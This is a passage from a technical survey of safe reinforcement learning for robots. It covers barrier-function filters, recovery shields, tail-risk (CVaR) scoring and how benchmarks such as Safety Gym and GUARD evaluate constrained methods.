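minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

In the simplest case, a robot moves along a line with a wall at x = 0, and the action is its velocity, so ẋ = u. With h = x and α = 1, the condition becomes u ≥ −x. The filter has these effects:

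| Position x | Proposed u | Executed u |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |

If the policy keeps proposing −2 from x = 0.5, the position follows 0.5e^(−t). The robot is 0.18 from the wall after one second and 0.07 after two, and it never reaches the wall.

Cheng and co-authors combined a control barrier function filter with reinforcement learning in 2019. Their method, RL-CBF, uses a quadratic program to correct a model-free learner's actions before they reach the system. It learns the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error estimate with each prediction. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Cheng's team tested the method on a pendulum and on adaptive cruise control, in which a car must keep its distance from the one ahead, and trained the agent on the corrected actions.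 Both tasks have few state variables and an obvious safety margin. The safety guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty, because the filter relies on learned dynamics.

### How the guarantee can fail

The wall example works because its model is exact. Suppose the model omits a wind that pushes the robot towards the wall at 0.3, so that ẋ = u − 0.3. The filter still allows u = −x. With this control, a robot starting from 0.5 follows x = −0.3 + 0.8e^(−t) and hits the wall after about one second, even though the filter allowed every action.

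A designer who knows that the disturbance never exceeds 0.3 can require u ≥ −x + 0.3 instead. This restores the guarantee, but when there is no disturbance the robot can get no closer than 0.3 to the wall. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) derives a similar margin for a related filter. That margin equals the model's error multiplied by the steepness of the safety function, so a poor model makes the filter very cautious.

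Actuator limits cause a different failure. Real motors change a robot's speed gradually, so a more realistic action is acceleration, limited to 1 in either direction. At x = 0.5 with a velocity of −2, the robot needs a distance of v²/2 = 2 to stop but has only 0.5, so no action can prevent it from hitting the wall. The function h = x fails here because its rate of change is the velocity, which the action cannot change instantly. The designer needs a function that accounts for braking distance, such as h = x − v²/2 for a robot moving towards the wall. Such a function is easy to find for motion along a line, but much harder to find for a walking robot.

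Even with good functions for each obstacle, their conditions can conflict. For example, if the velocity-controlled robot from earlier is at x = 0.5 and an obstacle at 0.8 approaches it with velocity −1, the wall's condition requires u ≥ −0.5 and the obstacle's requires u ≤ −0.7. No action satisfies both, so the quadratic program is infeasible. The software can relax a condition or switch to an emergency action, but the original proof doesn't cover either response.

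*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists infeasibility and deadlock among the open problems for these filters. A deadlock can occur when the goal lies directly behind a hazard. The policy proposes driving straight ahead, the nearest safe action is to stop, and the robot stays stopped indefinitely.

### Sensitivity to how actions are parameterized

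Projection picks the nearest safe action, and what counts as near depends on how the designer scales the controls. When there is a single linear condition b · u ≤ c, Cirrincione and Fagiolini give the solution directly:

u* = u − b · max(0, b · u − c) / ‖b‖²

Suppose a robot proposes to drive at full speed without turning, (turn, drive) = (0, 1), and safety requires drive − turn ≤ 0.5. The formula gives (0.25, 0.75). If the designer rescales the turning command so that 0.5 turns the robot as much as 1 did before, the condition becomes drive − 2 · turn ≤ 0.5, and the formula gives (0.2, 0.9). The robot now turns more, equivalent to 0.4 on the old scale, and slows only to 0.9 instead of 0.75. Rescaling the command therefore changes how the robot avoids the hazard, even though the hazard and the proposed movement are the same.

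Ray and colleagues caution Safety Gym's users that techniques which project to the closest safe action "can be sensitive to action parameterization". They scaled every action to between −1 and 1, which in their experience helps neural networks learn, and otherwise set the controls through hand-tuning and the simulator's defaults. They suggest that future designs could make equal distances between actions correspond to equal amounts of energy.

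This is one of the few places where the environments, and not just the scoring, may disadvantage strict methods. The designers chose a scaling that suits a network that learns its own actions, and a filter receives the same scaling. The effect is probably modest, because a researcher can define distance differently inside the filter without changing the environment.

### A recovery shield against CPO and PPO-Lagrangian

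*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) compares a shield directly with expected-cost methods. The shield has a backup controller and a control invariant set in which that controller keeps the robot safe. It learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes. Before each action, it checks whether the robot could take the proposed action once and then return to the invariant set under the backup controller without a violation. To do this, it predicts a region that should contain the robot at each future step. If all these regions are safe and the last lies inside the invariant set, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

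The guarantee again uses Boole's inequality, bounding the risk over an episode by the sum of the risks at each step. If each step is allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000, at least 90% of 1,000-step episodes should be safe. This is a chance constraint, and it holds only if the learned model's error estimates are reliable and every episode starts inside the invariant set.

The ten tasks include balancing a pole on a cart, driving to a target past obstacles or under a speed limit, and the hopping robot Hopper. Each cell gives the share of safe episodes at the end of training and the average return, over five seeds:

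| Task | Recovery shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 100%, 200 | 100%, 200 | 91%, 188 |
| Cartpole 2 | 100%, 31 | 98%, 152 | 81%, 171 |
| Mountain Car | 100%, 91 | 99.5%, −30 | 88%, 73 |
| Obstacle | 100%, 32.2 | 100%, 32.5 | 100%, 32.9 |
| Obstacle 2 | 100%, 22.9 | 94%, 15.3 | 0%, 34.2 |
| Obstacle 3 | 100%, 4.7 | 90%, 8.6 | 15%, 33.4 |
| Obstacle 4 | 100%, 15.5 | 92%, 8.6 | 0%, 33.4 |
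| Road | 100%, 23.0 | 97%, 22.9 | 0%, 22.9 |
| Road 2D | 100%, 23.9 | 97%, 24.0 | 7%, 24.1 |
| Hopper | 100%, 1,000 | 98%, 1,005 | 0%, 624 |

The shield is the only one of the three with no unsafe episodes on any task. On Road, this safety did not reduce its return, which matched that of PPO-Lagrangian, a method that broke the speed limit in every episode. On Cartpole 2, where the cart has to move at a target velocity while balancing the pole, the shield's return was about a fifth of CPO's.

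PPO-Lagrangian may have met its limit on average cost even where it scored zero. CPO's higher scores show that a method designed for expected cost can keep most episodes safe, at least on small tasks, but CPO still had unsafe episodes on eight of the ten tasks.

Goodall states that the comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is "not directly fair", because the shield makes strictly stronger assumptions. Its backup controller and invariant set come from outside the learning process, whereas the other two methods are given no prior information about the system. Goodall also tests two older shields that use the exact dynamics. They had no unsafe episodes either, but Goodall had to remove the noise and disturbances from their environments, which made that comparison unfair to the newer shield.

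The 100% figures also describe the end of training. The paper reports that violations occurred early on, when the learned model's error estimates were unreliable, but gives no count. The policy under the shield remained unsafe throughout training, so the robot still needs the shield afterward.

On Hopper, the shield overruled the learned policy at every one of the 1,000 steps, so the backup controller chose every action. The return of exactly 1,000 is the reward for staying upright, with nothing added for moving forward. A table of safety and return makes this look like a tie with CPO because it leaves out how often the shield intervened. Goodall attributes the result to the quality of the backup controller and the size of its invariant set, and calls finding large enough sets for such robots an open challenge.

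### What these methods need and what the benchmarks provide

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium supply some of the required knowledge, but not in a form that these methods can use directly:

| Requirement | What the benchmarks provide |
|---|---|
| Dynamics, or bounds on the model's error | A simulator and a model file for each robot, but no equations or error bounds |
| Positions and sizes of obstacles | Lidar readings by default, with exact positions available through the code |
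| Future motion of other objects | Moving gremlins, with no forecast |
| Backup controller | None |
| Set of states from which safety can be maintained | None, since the cost marks only current violations |

Dynamics models and barrier functions are harder to build for some robots than for others. A researcher could write down approximate dynamics for Point and build a barrier function from its braking distance. Doggo is much harder to model because its feet repeatedly make and break contact with the ground. Goodall expects Gaussian processes to become computationally demanding above about 20 state variables, and notes that the computation needed to find safe sets by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

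Krasowski and colleagues point out that barrier functions are hard to find when obstacles move, as the benchmarks' gremlins do. Goodall's shield can handle moving obstacles if it is given a model of their motion, but learning that model remains an open problem.

Most papers on provable safety test their methods outside Safety Gym. Krasowski and colleagues list 21 general-purpose methods, including their own, tested mostly on pendulums, quadrotors, cruise control and grid worlds. The list includes no Safety Gym tasks. Results from provable safety research can therefore rarely be compared with results from Safety Gym.

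### Is leaving them out a fair restriction?

A defender of the benchmarks can reply that they test model-free learning, and that a method with a model and a backup controller is solving an easier problem. This reply has considerable merit. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods cannot be applied without a suitable model, and that the main advantage of soft constraints is that the agent learns about safety from experience. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym with hard-to-simulate situations in mind, such as interactions between people and AI systems, and nobody has a conformant model of a person. Goodall's results show how difficult it is to interpret a ranking when one method has a backup controller and the others don't.

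The restriction concerns access to a model, not the strictness of the constraint. Sauté pursues an almost-sure budget without a model, and the shared libraries include it. A Lagrangian method given the robot's equations of motion would raise the same fairness question as a shield.

However, the benchmark's designers and its libraries don't limit safe reinforcement learning to model-free methods. Ray and colleagues cite action-correcting methods among the successes of constrained reinforcement learning, and they warn people who would use such methods in Safety Gym about parameterization, though their own baseline experiments don't include one. OmniSafe includes algorithms that plan with a learned model. But the libraries don't supply prior knowledge that every competitor could share. Supplying it would also make it possible to compare methods separately by level of prior knowledge.

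Restricting a benchmark to model-free learning also cannot justify the budget of 25 or averaging episode costs. Such a benchmark could still report how many episodes contain a violation, as Goodall does for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

Designers of industrial robots often know the equations of motion and have a controller that can bring the machine to a halt. A ranking of methods that ignore this knowledge isn't relevant to their problem. They need to know how much a shield reduces reward on a realistic task, and the standard benchmarks have produced almost no evidence on that.

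## What scoring the worst episodes reveals

Almost-sure budgets, reachability methods and shields all aim to limit what can happen in a single episode, so average cost is a poor test of them. A few recent papers score trained policies by their worst episodes. Their results confirm that a policy can meet the cost limit on average and still have episodes with very high costs. But many of the expected-cost policies tested exceed the limit on average too, as do some methods built to control the worst episodes.

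### Conditional value at risk

The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst stated fraction of episodes. Let C be the episodic cost, and let F⁻¹(u) be the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed. For the worst fraction α,

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, set α to 0.1. They run each trained policy for 100 episodes, sort the costs from lowest to highest, and average the last ten:

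CVaR_0.1 ≈ (C₍₉₁₎ + C₍₉₂₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎) / 10

They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is within the budget. Policy A, whose episodes all cost 25, is tail-safe at a budget of 25. Policy B is not, because it costs 400 in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest, so its worst tenth averages 200.

A CVaR limit is stricter than a limit on the mean, since the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes cannot be lower than the average over all episodes. It is weaker than an almost-sure budget, because a policy with a cost of 250 in 1% of its episodes and zero in the rest has a CVaR of 25 and so meets a limit of 25. CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the highest possible cost as α shrinks towards zero.

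A tail-safe policy exceeds the budget in fewer than 10% of its episodes, because otherwise every episode in the worst tenth would cost more than 25. But CVaR does not limit the any-violation rate, so policy A passes even though every one of its episodes contains a violation.

Limiting the mean cost only loosely limits the cost of the worst episodes. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, show that, apart from errors in the learned cost estimates, a mean of at most d guarantees only that CVaR_α, the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, is at most d/α. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, this bound is 250. A mean of 2.5 would guarantee a CVaR of at most 25.

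Keswani and colleagues propose an algorithm that raises its multiplier λ when the CVaR of recent episodes' costs exceeds the budget. But their main Safety-Gymnasium results give only the average cost, so they do not show whether the algorithm controlled the tail. The benchmark's convention thus affects even papers whose methods target something other than average cost.

### Five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks

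Tetteh and Fleming tested five expected-cost algorithms at the usual budget of 25. Four of them appeared in earlier sections. The fifth, FOCOPS, enforces the same kind of constraint using only first-order gradients. They trained for one million steps and evaluated each final policy on 100 new layouts. During evaluation, the policy always took its mean action, without the random noise used in training.

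| Task | Algorithm (training runs) | Return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 1 | SAC-Lagrangian (3) | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| Point Goal, level 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian (3) | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| Point Goal, level 1 | FOCOPS (3) | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| Point Goal, level 1 | PPO-Lagrangian (4) | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| Point Goal, level 1 | CPO (3) | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Point Goal, level 2 | TRPO-Lagrangian (3) | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
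| Point Goal, level 2 | SAC-Lagrangian (1) | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| Point Button, level 1 | FOCOPS (3) | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| Point Button, level 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian (2) | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, so none of these results is tail-safe. CPO's average is the most clearly misleading. Its mean cost of 19 passes the usual test, but the worst tenth of its episodes account for almost three quarters of its total cost, and the rest average about 6.

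TRPO-Lagrangian's costs are much more evenly spread. Even without the worst tenth, its episodes average a cost of 40, well over the budget. Neither algorithm is safe, but CPO looks safer by mean cost and TRPO-Lagrangian slightly safer by CVaR.

The other eight rows complicate the claim that benchmarks favor expected-cost methods by hiding bad episodes behind a good average. Their mean costs are already about twice the budget or more, so the usual test would reject them without CVaR. Here, the Lagrangian policies with high returns miss the mean-cost target they were trained to meet.

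### Why the averages differ from the 2019 results

In Ray and colleagues' experiments, Lagrangian methods roughly met the average budget and CPO usually didn't. Tetteh and Fleming do not investigate this difference, so any explanation is an inference.

Training time is a strong candidate explanation, because λ takes time to settle. Ray and colleagues trained the Point robot for ten million steps, ten times as long. Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million steps, and their Lagrangian version of PPO had an average cost of 25.5 on the same Goal task.

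Deterministic evaluation may also affect the results. A Lagrangian method adjusts λ to the cost of a policy that adds noise to its actions, and removing the noise can raise or lower that cost. The robot may steer around hazards more accurately, but it may also get stuck in one that random movements would have taken it out of.

The way the software combines costs is a less likely explanation for the high averages. In the audit, the costs of simultaneous violations of different kinds add up, while Safety Gym caps the cost of a step at 1. But only hazards incur cost in level 1 of Goal, so this difference cannot explain the high averages there. Adding costs together may increase the totals in the other two tasks.

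Results also vary widely between experiments that use the same algorithm. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 in the audit but 7 in the experiments of Keswani and colleagues. Settings, software or a few bad training runs may therefore matter more than the type of constraint. The audit's results apply to the particular policies it tested, and other versions of the same algorithms may behave differently.

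### Four stricter constraints on crowded floors

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget using four families of constraints, in 38 training runs with one seed per configuration:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) trains a reachability critic. One version follows RESPO, pursuing reward in states the critic considers feasible and reducing violations elsewhere.
- Budget as state (4 runs) follows Sauté and varies the budget and the penalty.
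- A tail-driven Lagrangian (12 runs) keeps SAC-Lagrangian's ordinary cost critic but updates λ from an estimate of the tail.
- A quantile critic (9 runs) predicts 32 points of the distribution of future cost for each state and action, and penalizes actions by the average of the highest ones.

The first two families ran only on level 1 of Point Goal, and the other two also ran on Point Button. None of the evaluated policies was tail-safe. As the constraints became stricter, returns fell towards zero, but CVaR on Point Goal stayed above about 130 and often rose. On Point Button, CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

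Policies with almost no return and a CVaR above 130 are worse than standing still, which suggests that learning failed. These failures are therefore not evidence that reward and safety are incompatible in these tasks.

Some of the estimates were also very noisy. The tail-driven Lagrangian used the ten most recent training episodes, so the version that calculates CVaR_0.1 used only the worst of the ten, and one unlucky layout could push λ up sharply.

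*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small maze to show that caution can obstruct learning. A short path to the goal usually has a low cost but occasionally a very high one, and a longer path has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent that penalized CVaR took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long path and exploring too little to correct the error.

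The proposed remedy is to explore optimistically. The agent trains several critics and, while collecting data, favors actions that might have a high reward and a low cost, given the spread of the critics' estimates. In the maze, this agent found the long path.

### Safe tails in the velocity tasks

Tetteh and Fleming adapted this idea in a method called OQ-SAC, which combines optimistic exploration with quantile cost critics and a fixed λ chosen for each task. They compared it with two Lagrangian methods on four velocity tasks and four navigation tasks, mostly with three seeds. Each cell gives return, mean cost and CVaR_0.1:

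| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868; 0; 0 | 3,255; 308; 597 | 3,146; 548; 581 |
| Hopper | 877; 0.1; 1.0 | 1,164; 70; 97 | 517; 7.5; 18 |
| Ant | 2,656; 0.9; 0.9 | 2,909; 2.9; 6.1 | 171; 4.1; 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 2.4; 10.7 | 1,273; 1.6; 6.8 | 551; 52; 54 |
| Point Push | −0.1; 20; 204 | 0.0; 8; 76 | 0.6; 49; 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe with every seed on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and with four of five on Walker2d. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe with every seed on Ant and Walker2d. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task. On Point Push, OQ-SAC and SAC-Lagrangian met the average budget but were not tail-safe. OQ-SAC's worst ten episodes accounted for nearly all of its cost.

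On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where SAC-Lagrangian had the worst tails, lowering the limit on average cost made it tail-safe without a new type of constraint. Tetteh and Fleming retrained the Lagrangian methods with lower limits and still scored them against a tail budget of 25. SAC-Lagrangian met that budget with a limit of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper. PPO-Lagrangian met it on Hopper with a limit of 5, but exceeded it on HalfCheetah at every limit tested.

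With this approach, SAC-Lagrangian's return on HalfCheetah was only 1,693, about 40% below OQ-SAC's. Each setting had just one seed, so the experiment shows that such policies exist but not how reliably training produces them.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced OQ-SAC's CVaR penalty with one on expected cost, the policies were still tail-safe with every seed on both tasks, and the return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. These versions kept the fixed λ, which may explain much of the result. In a single run on Ant, an adjustable λ led to a final return of −628.

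WCSAC, which targets CVaR directly, had no consistent advantage. It was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and on Ant, where its return was −683, but its CVaR on Hopper was 180. Targeting the tail was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it in these experiments.

### When the tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast between the two groups of tasks to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In a separate set of 200 episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every HalfCheetah episode and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with median returns of about 2,900 in these safe episodes. On level 2 of Point Goal, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On Point Button, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were within budget.

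Part of this explanation is true by definition. A tail-safe policy must keep at least 91 of 100 test episodes within budget, so its safe episodes have to be frequent. The finding that safe episodes can also have high returns in the velocity tasks is more informative. A running robot can stay just below the speed limit in every episode, whereas a new layout can put hazards between a navigating robot and its goal.

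To test the role of hazards, the researchers varied their number in level 1 of Point Goal, with one training run each:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With two hazards, only six episodes exceeded the budget, but their average cost must have been at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116. Counting the episodes over budget would not show how far they exceeded it. In the other runs, the tail got worse as the number of hazards increased.

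However, because λ was fixed at 0.06, the experiment cannot show whether a different value would have produced a safe policy. Returns were almost the same with one, four and eight hazards, so the penalty may have been too weak to make the robot take detours. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of safe, rewarding episodes from other differences between running and navigating, because every task with a controllable tail was a running task.

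### Adding rare, expensive events

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, changed the cost signal itself so that mean and tail could separate. In place of the benchmark's costs, they used

c(s, a) = c_a · ‖a‖² + c_b · 1(‖o(s)‖ > 15)

The first term slightly penalizes large actions. The second adds a spike whenever the length of the observation vector o(s) exceeds 15. In the Goal and Push tasks, c_a is 0.005, c_b is 10, and the average cost per step must not exceed 0.65. A policy can therefore have a spike on roughly 6% of its steps and still pass.

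BCPPO is a version of PPO with a PID-controlled λ on mean cost. It trains five cost critics and penalizes actions on which they disagree, since disagreement may indicate too little experience. CPPO gives extra weight to the episodes with the highest cost. The comparison ran seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, for 175 runs of about one million steps each. The table gives the return, mean cost per step and CVaR for five of the methods.

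| Method | Goal | Push |
|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 17.4; 0.12; 0.17 | 0.72; 0.10; 0.20 |
| CPPO | 17.1; 0.02; 0.05 | 0.19; 0.13; 0.28 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8; 1.46; 2.01 | 0.41; 0.44; 1.33 |
| CPO | 25.1; 1.12; 1.70 | 0.31; 0.69; 1.46 |
| WCSAC | −0.01; 0.01; 0.01 | −2.25; 0.61; 1.08 |

On Push, PPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost within the limit, but its CVaR was twice the limit. WCSAC also met the limit on average and exceeded it in CVaR, although it targets the tail. On Goal, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO exceeded the limit even on average, as did most of the policies in the audit. No competitor had both a higher mean return and a lower mean CVaR than BCPPO on any task.

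Of the 175 final policies, only 18 met the budget in mean cost but exceeded it in CVaR, even though the cost function was designed to produce such hidden tails.

That count is uncertain because Hou and colleagues evaluated each policy on only 20 episodes, so the worst 5% was a single episode. A sample that small can easily miss rare failures. The spikes also don't correspond to any physical hazard, and BCPPO's final policies never triggered a spike on Hopper during evaluation.

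The results also do not isolate the effect of the disagreement penalty, which works only when λ is positive. That happened in 14% of updates overall and 0.1% on Ant. Removing the penalty in shorter runs improved the tail on one task and made it slightly worse on two.

### Switching between reward and recovery

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, use the distribution of recent costs to decide what the next update should do. SteinGate divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. It then compares these numbers with a reference distribution that represents acceptable behavior, using a measure of mismatch called the Stein discrepancy. From this it calculates

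U = risk under the reference + λ · discrepancy

where λ is a fixed weight. If U is at most 0.10, CPO's update pursues reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost until the distribution looks acceptable again. The proof that U bounds the true risk assumes a weight of at least 1, but the experiments used 0.1 for costs between zero and the budget, so the proof as stated does not cover them.

Chemingui and colleagues trained with six seeds for ten million steps. They report the share of episodes that stayed within the budget of 25 during the last fifth of training. Here, each share is followed by the average return of those episodes. The EVO method fits a statistical model of extreme values to the highest costs.

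| Method | Point Goal | Point Circle | Car Goal | Car Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26%, 19.2 | 78%, 47.2 | 26%, 22.9 | 58%, 18.2 |
| EVO | 99%, 3.7 | 99%, 44.3 | 100%, 3.2 | 100%, 15.6 |
| Sauté | 56%, 14.3 | 99%, 41.3 | 58%, 17.5 | 100%, 14.3 |
| Simmer | 86%, 12.3 | 92%, 40.8 | 70%, 15.6 | 98%, 14.5 |
| SteinGate | 99%, 9.8 | 99%, 46.2 | 100%, 12.7 | 100%, 16.8 |

CPO has the highest return on every task among episodes that stay within budget. Multiplying that return by the share of episodes within budget gives a rough overall score that counts episodes over budget as zero. By this score, SteinGate comes first on three tasks and Simmer on Point Goal, while CPO comes last on both Circle tasks and second to last on both Goal tasks. Sauté aims to stay within budget almost surely, but it exceeded the budget in over 40% of episodes on the Goal tasks.

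These results also weaken the more pessimistic reading of the audit, in which every strict method on Point Goal either lost its return or stayed far over budget. With ten times as much training, SteinGate kept about half of CPO's return and stayed within budget in almost every episode. But the two studies measure different things, so SteinGate could still fail the CVaR test if the remaining 1% of episodes had high enough costs.

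The method caps each episode's cost at the budget, so it treats an episode that costs 26 the same as one that costs 1,000. On the Goal tasks, each decision also relies on only 16 episodes, so a failure that occurs in 1% of episodes is absent from 85% of batches.

SteinGate's advantage over CPO may come partly from a stricter target. Its reference distribution spans zero to the budget and has a mean of 2/7 of the budget, or about 7 unsafe steps, while CPO trained with a limit of 25. Lower limits made some Lagrangian policies tail-safe in the audit, so a fair test would also train CPO with a limit near 7. Chemingui and colleagues do not report such a test.

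## Benchmarks and reporting rules that would treat both kinds of constraint fairly

The standard benchmarks don't score the worst episodes or the share of episodes with at least one violation. Five other benchmarks differ from the Safety Gym design in ways that could make comparisons fairer.

### Five other designs

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with robot arms, a drone and "ghosts", hazards that slowly chase the robot. It trains every constrained method towards a cost of zero. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) uses much simpler systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a drone that moves in one or two dimensions, but gives the algorithm the equations of motion.

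*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six scenarios in the video game Doom, where the agent sees what a player would see. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs physics-based tasks on graphics processors, at 25 to 180 times the top speed of Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

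| Benchmark | Safety score | What the algorithm can use | Are zero violations possible? | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | Average cost and cost rate, with a target of zero | Observations and costs | Unclear, since most methods struggled to get there | CPO, Lagrangian methods, action-correcting layers |
| safe-control-gym | Share of time in violation | Equations of motion and constraint functions | Depends on the task | Classical controllers, PPO, SAC, a safety layer, a barrier-function filter |
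| HASARD | Average cost within a budget, plus hard-constraint versions | Images and graded costs | Yes, by design | Fixed penalty, Lagrangian, PID, Sauté, P3O |
| CRAX | Average cost within a budget | Sensor readings or images, and costs that are graded in some tasks | Unclear, since the lowest budget tested was 15 | The same five, plus FOCOPS and CRPO |
| SafeVLA-Bench | Share of safe episodes and depth of the worst violation | Nothing extra, since the margins come from recorded runs | Doubtful for some tasks | 24 instruction-following policies, without constrained reinforcement learning |

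### Strict targets with averaged scores

GUARD sets a cost target of zero. With a non-negative cost, this makes the expected-cost and almost-sure constraints identical, so the target favors neither. GUARD also includes per-step methods, which are scarce in the shared libraries. One such method, Safety Layer, learns a linear model of how an action changes the next step's cost. It then replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one whose predicted cost is within the limit.

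However, CPO and the Lagrangian methods struggled to reach zero cost, and Zhao and colleagues measure how far they fell short using average cost and cost rate. They divide both by unconstrained TRPO's results. Like dividing by PPO's results in Safety Gym, this can make a method look safer on a harder task, because the baseline's cost rises. For example, they conclude that most algorithms behave more safely when ghosts replace stationary hazards, but ghosts also raise TRPO's cost.

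The cost rate also counts against the action-correcting layers because they run unconstrained TRPO for the first third of training to collect data on unsafe behavior. If TRPO's cost is steady, a layer that prevented every later violation would still have a normalized cost rate of about one third.

In GUARD's overall results, these layers reduce cost more than CPO and the Lagrangian methods, but they come last in a comparison by category on four sets of tasks. The choice of robot probably explains much of this difference. Safety Layer worked well on the drone and a three-joint arm but badly on the four-legged Ant, whose costs a linear model predicts poorly.

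Safe-control-gym has a similar mismatch. Its constraints must hold at every step, but Yuan and colleagues report the share of time the system spends violating them, which is a cost rate.

The hard-constraint version of HASARD's Volcanic Venture avoids the mismatch. The agent jumps between platforms above lava. Normally it loses one health point for each step on the lava, and the cost is the health it loses. In the hard version, the first contact takes all its remaining health and ends the episode. The agent starts with 1,000 points, so if the cost is still the health lost, the average cost is 1,000 times the share of episodes with a violation. A limit of 50 on the average is then a 5% chance constraint, and an ordinary Lagrangian method can train for it.

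### Depth of the worst violation

Fan and colleagues measure how bad a violation was, not how long it lasted. One of their rules limits contact force to 200 newtons, and a contact of 201 newtons breaks it just as one of 500 does. For each rule they therefore calculate a signed margin ρ, in this case 200 minus the peak force, and convert it into a depth:

depth = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / Δ)

Here Δ is the distance from the limit to a severe level fixed in advance. For contact force, the severe level is 400 newtons, so a peak of 201 newtons has a depth of 0.005, 300 newtons has 0.5, and 400 or more has 1. An episode's score is its deepest violation of any rule, and the Violation Severity Index (VSI) is the average score over all episodes.

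Accumulated cost would misrepresent the severity of these violations. In episodes that broke a force limit, the longest stretch above the limit typically lasted one control step in the tabletop tasks and four in the kitchen tasks. An object the robot pushed aside typically stayed out of place for more than 40 steps. If each step in violation added a cost of 1, a 500-newton impact could receive a total cost of 1, while moving a salt shaker 6 millimeters could receive 45.

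On the tabletop tasks, 15 of the 18 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but they broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of their episodes. In the kitchen tasks, each policy broke a safety rule in 38% to 56% of its successful episodes.

Policies can also rank differently on the frequency and depth of their violations. The policy GR00T-N1.5 broke a rule in 59% of kitchen episodes and the policy π₀ in 56%, but π₀ had the higher VSI, at 0.318 against 0.268. Dividing each VSI by the violation rate gives an average depth of 0.57 for π₀'s unsafe episodes and 0.45 for GR00T-N1.5's.

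The scale is partly arbitrary. Fan and colleagues take the factor of two between 200 and 400 newtons from a standard for contact between robots and people, and describe it as a heuristic. The cap also means that a force of 4,000 newtons counts the same as one of 400. Still, moderate changes to the limits usually left the top-ranked policy unchanged (72 of 90 comparisons).

The comparison includes no constrained reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether methods for state-wise constraints would score better. But the scores can guide training. Fan and colleagues trained one policy to prefer its safe successes to unsafe ones from the same starting state. Over three training runs, its share of unsafe episodes fell from 15.0% to an average of 9.2%, while its success rate fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%.

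### Overshoot during training

CRAX adds a measure of how far a method exceeds its budget while it is learning:

CumViol = 1/(d · T) · ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

where C(t) is the policy's average episodic cost after t steps and T is the length of training. With a budget of 25, a method that averages 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards scores 0.2 × 50/25 = 0.4.

Tomilin and colleagues calculate overshoot for four methods on the easiest level of each task. P3O learned fastest on average but had the highest overshoot on seven of the eight tasks. On a task where a humanoid must keep to a speed limit, all four methods finished within the budget, so a table of final results would not show that only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout training.

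The measure divides by the budget d, so it suits positive budgets but is undefined at zero. Like the normalized violation of Ray and colleagues, it also lets safe episodes offset dangerous ones.

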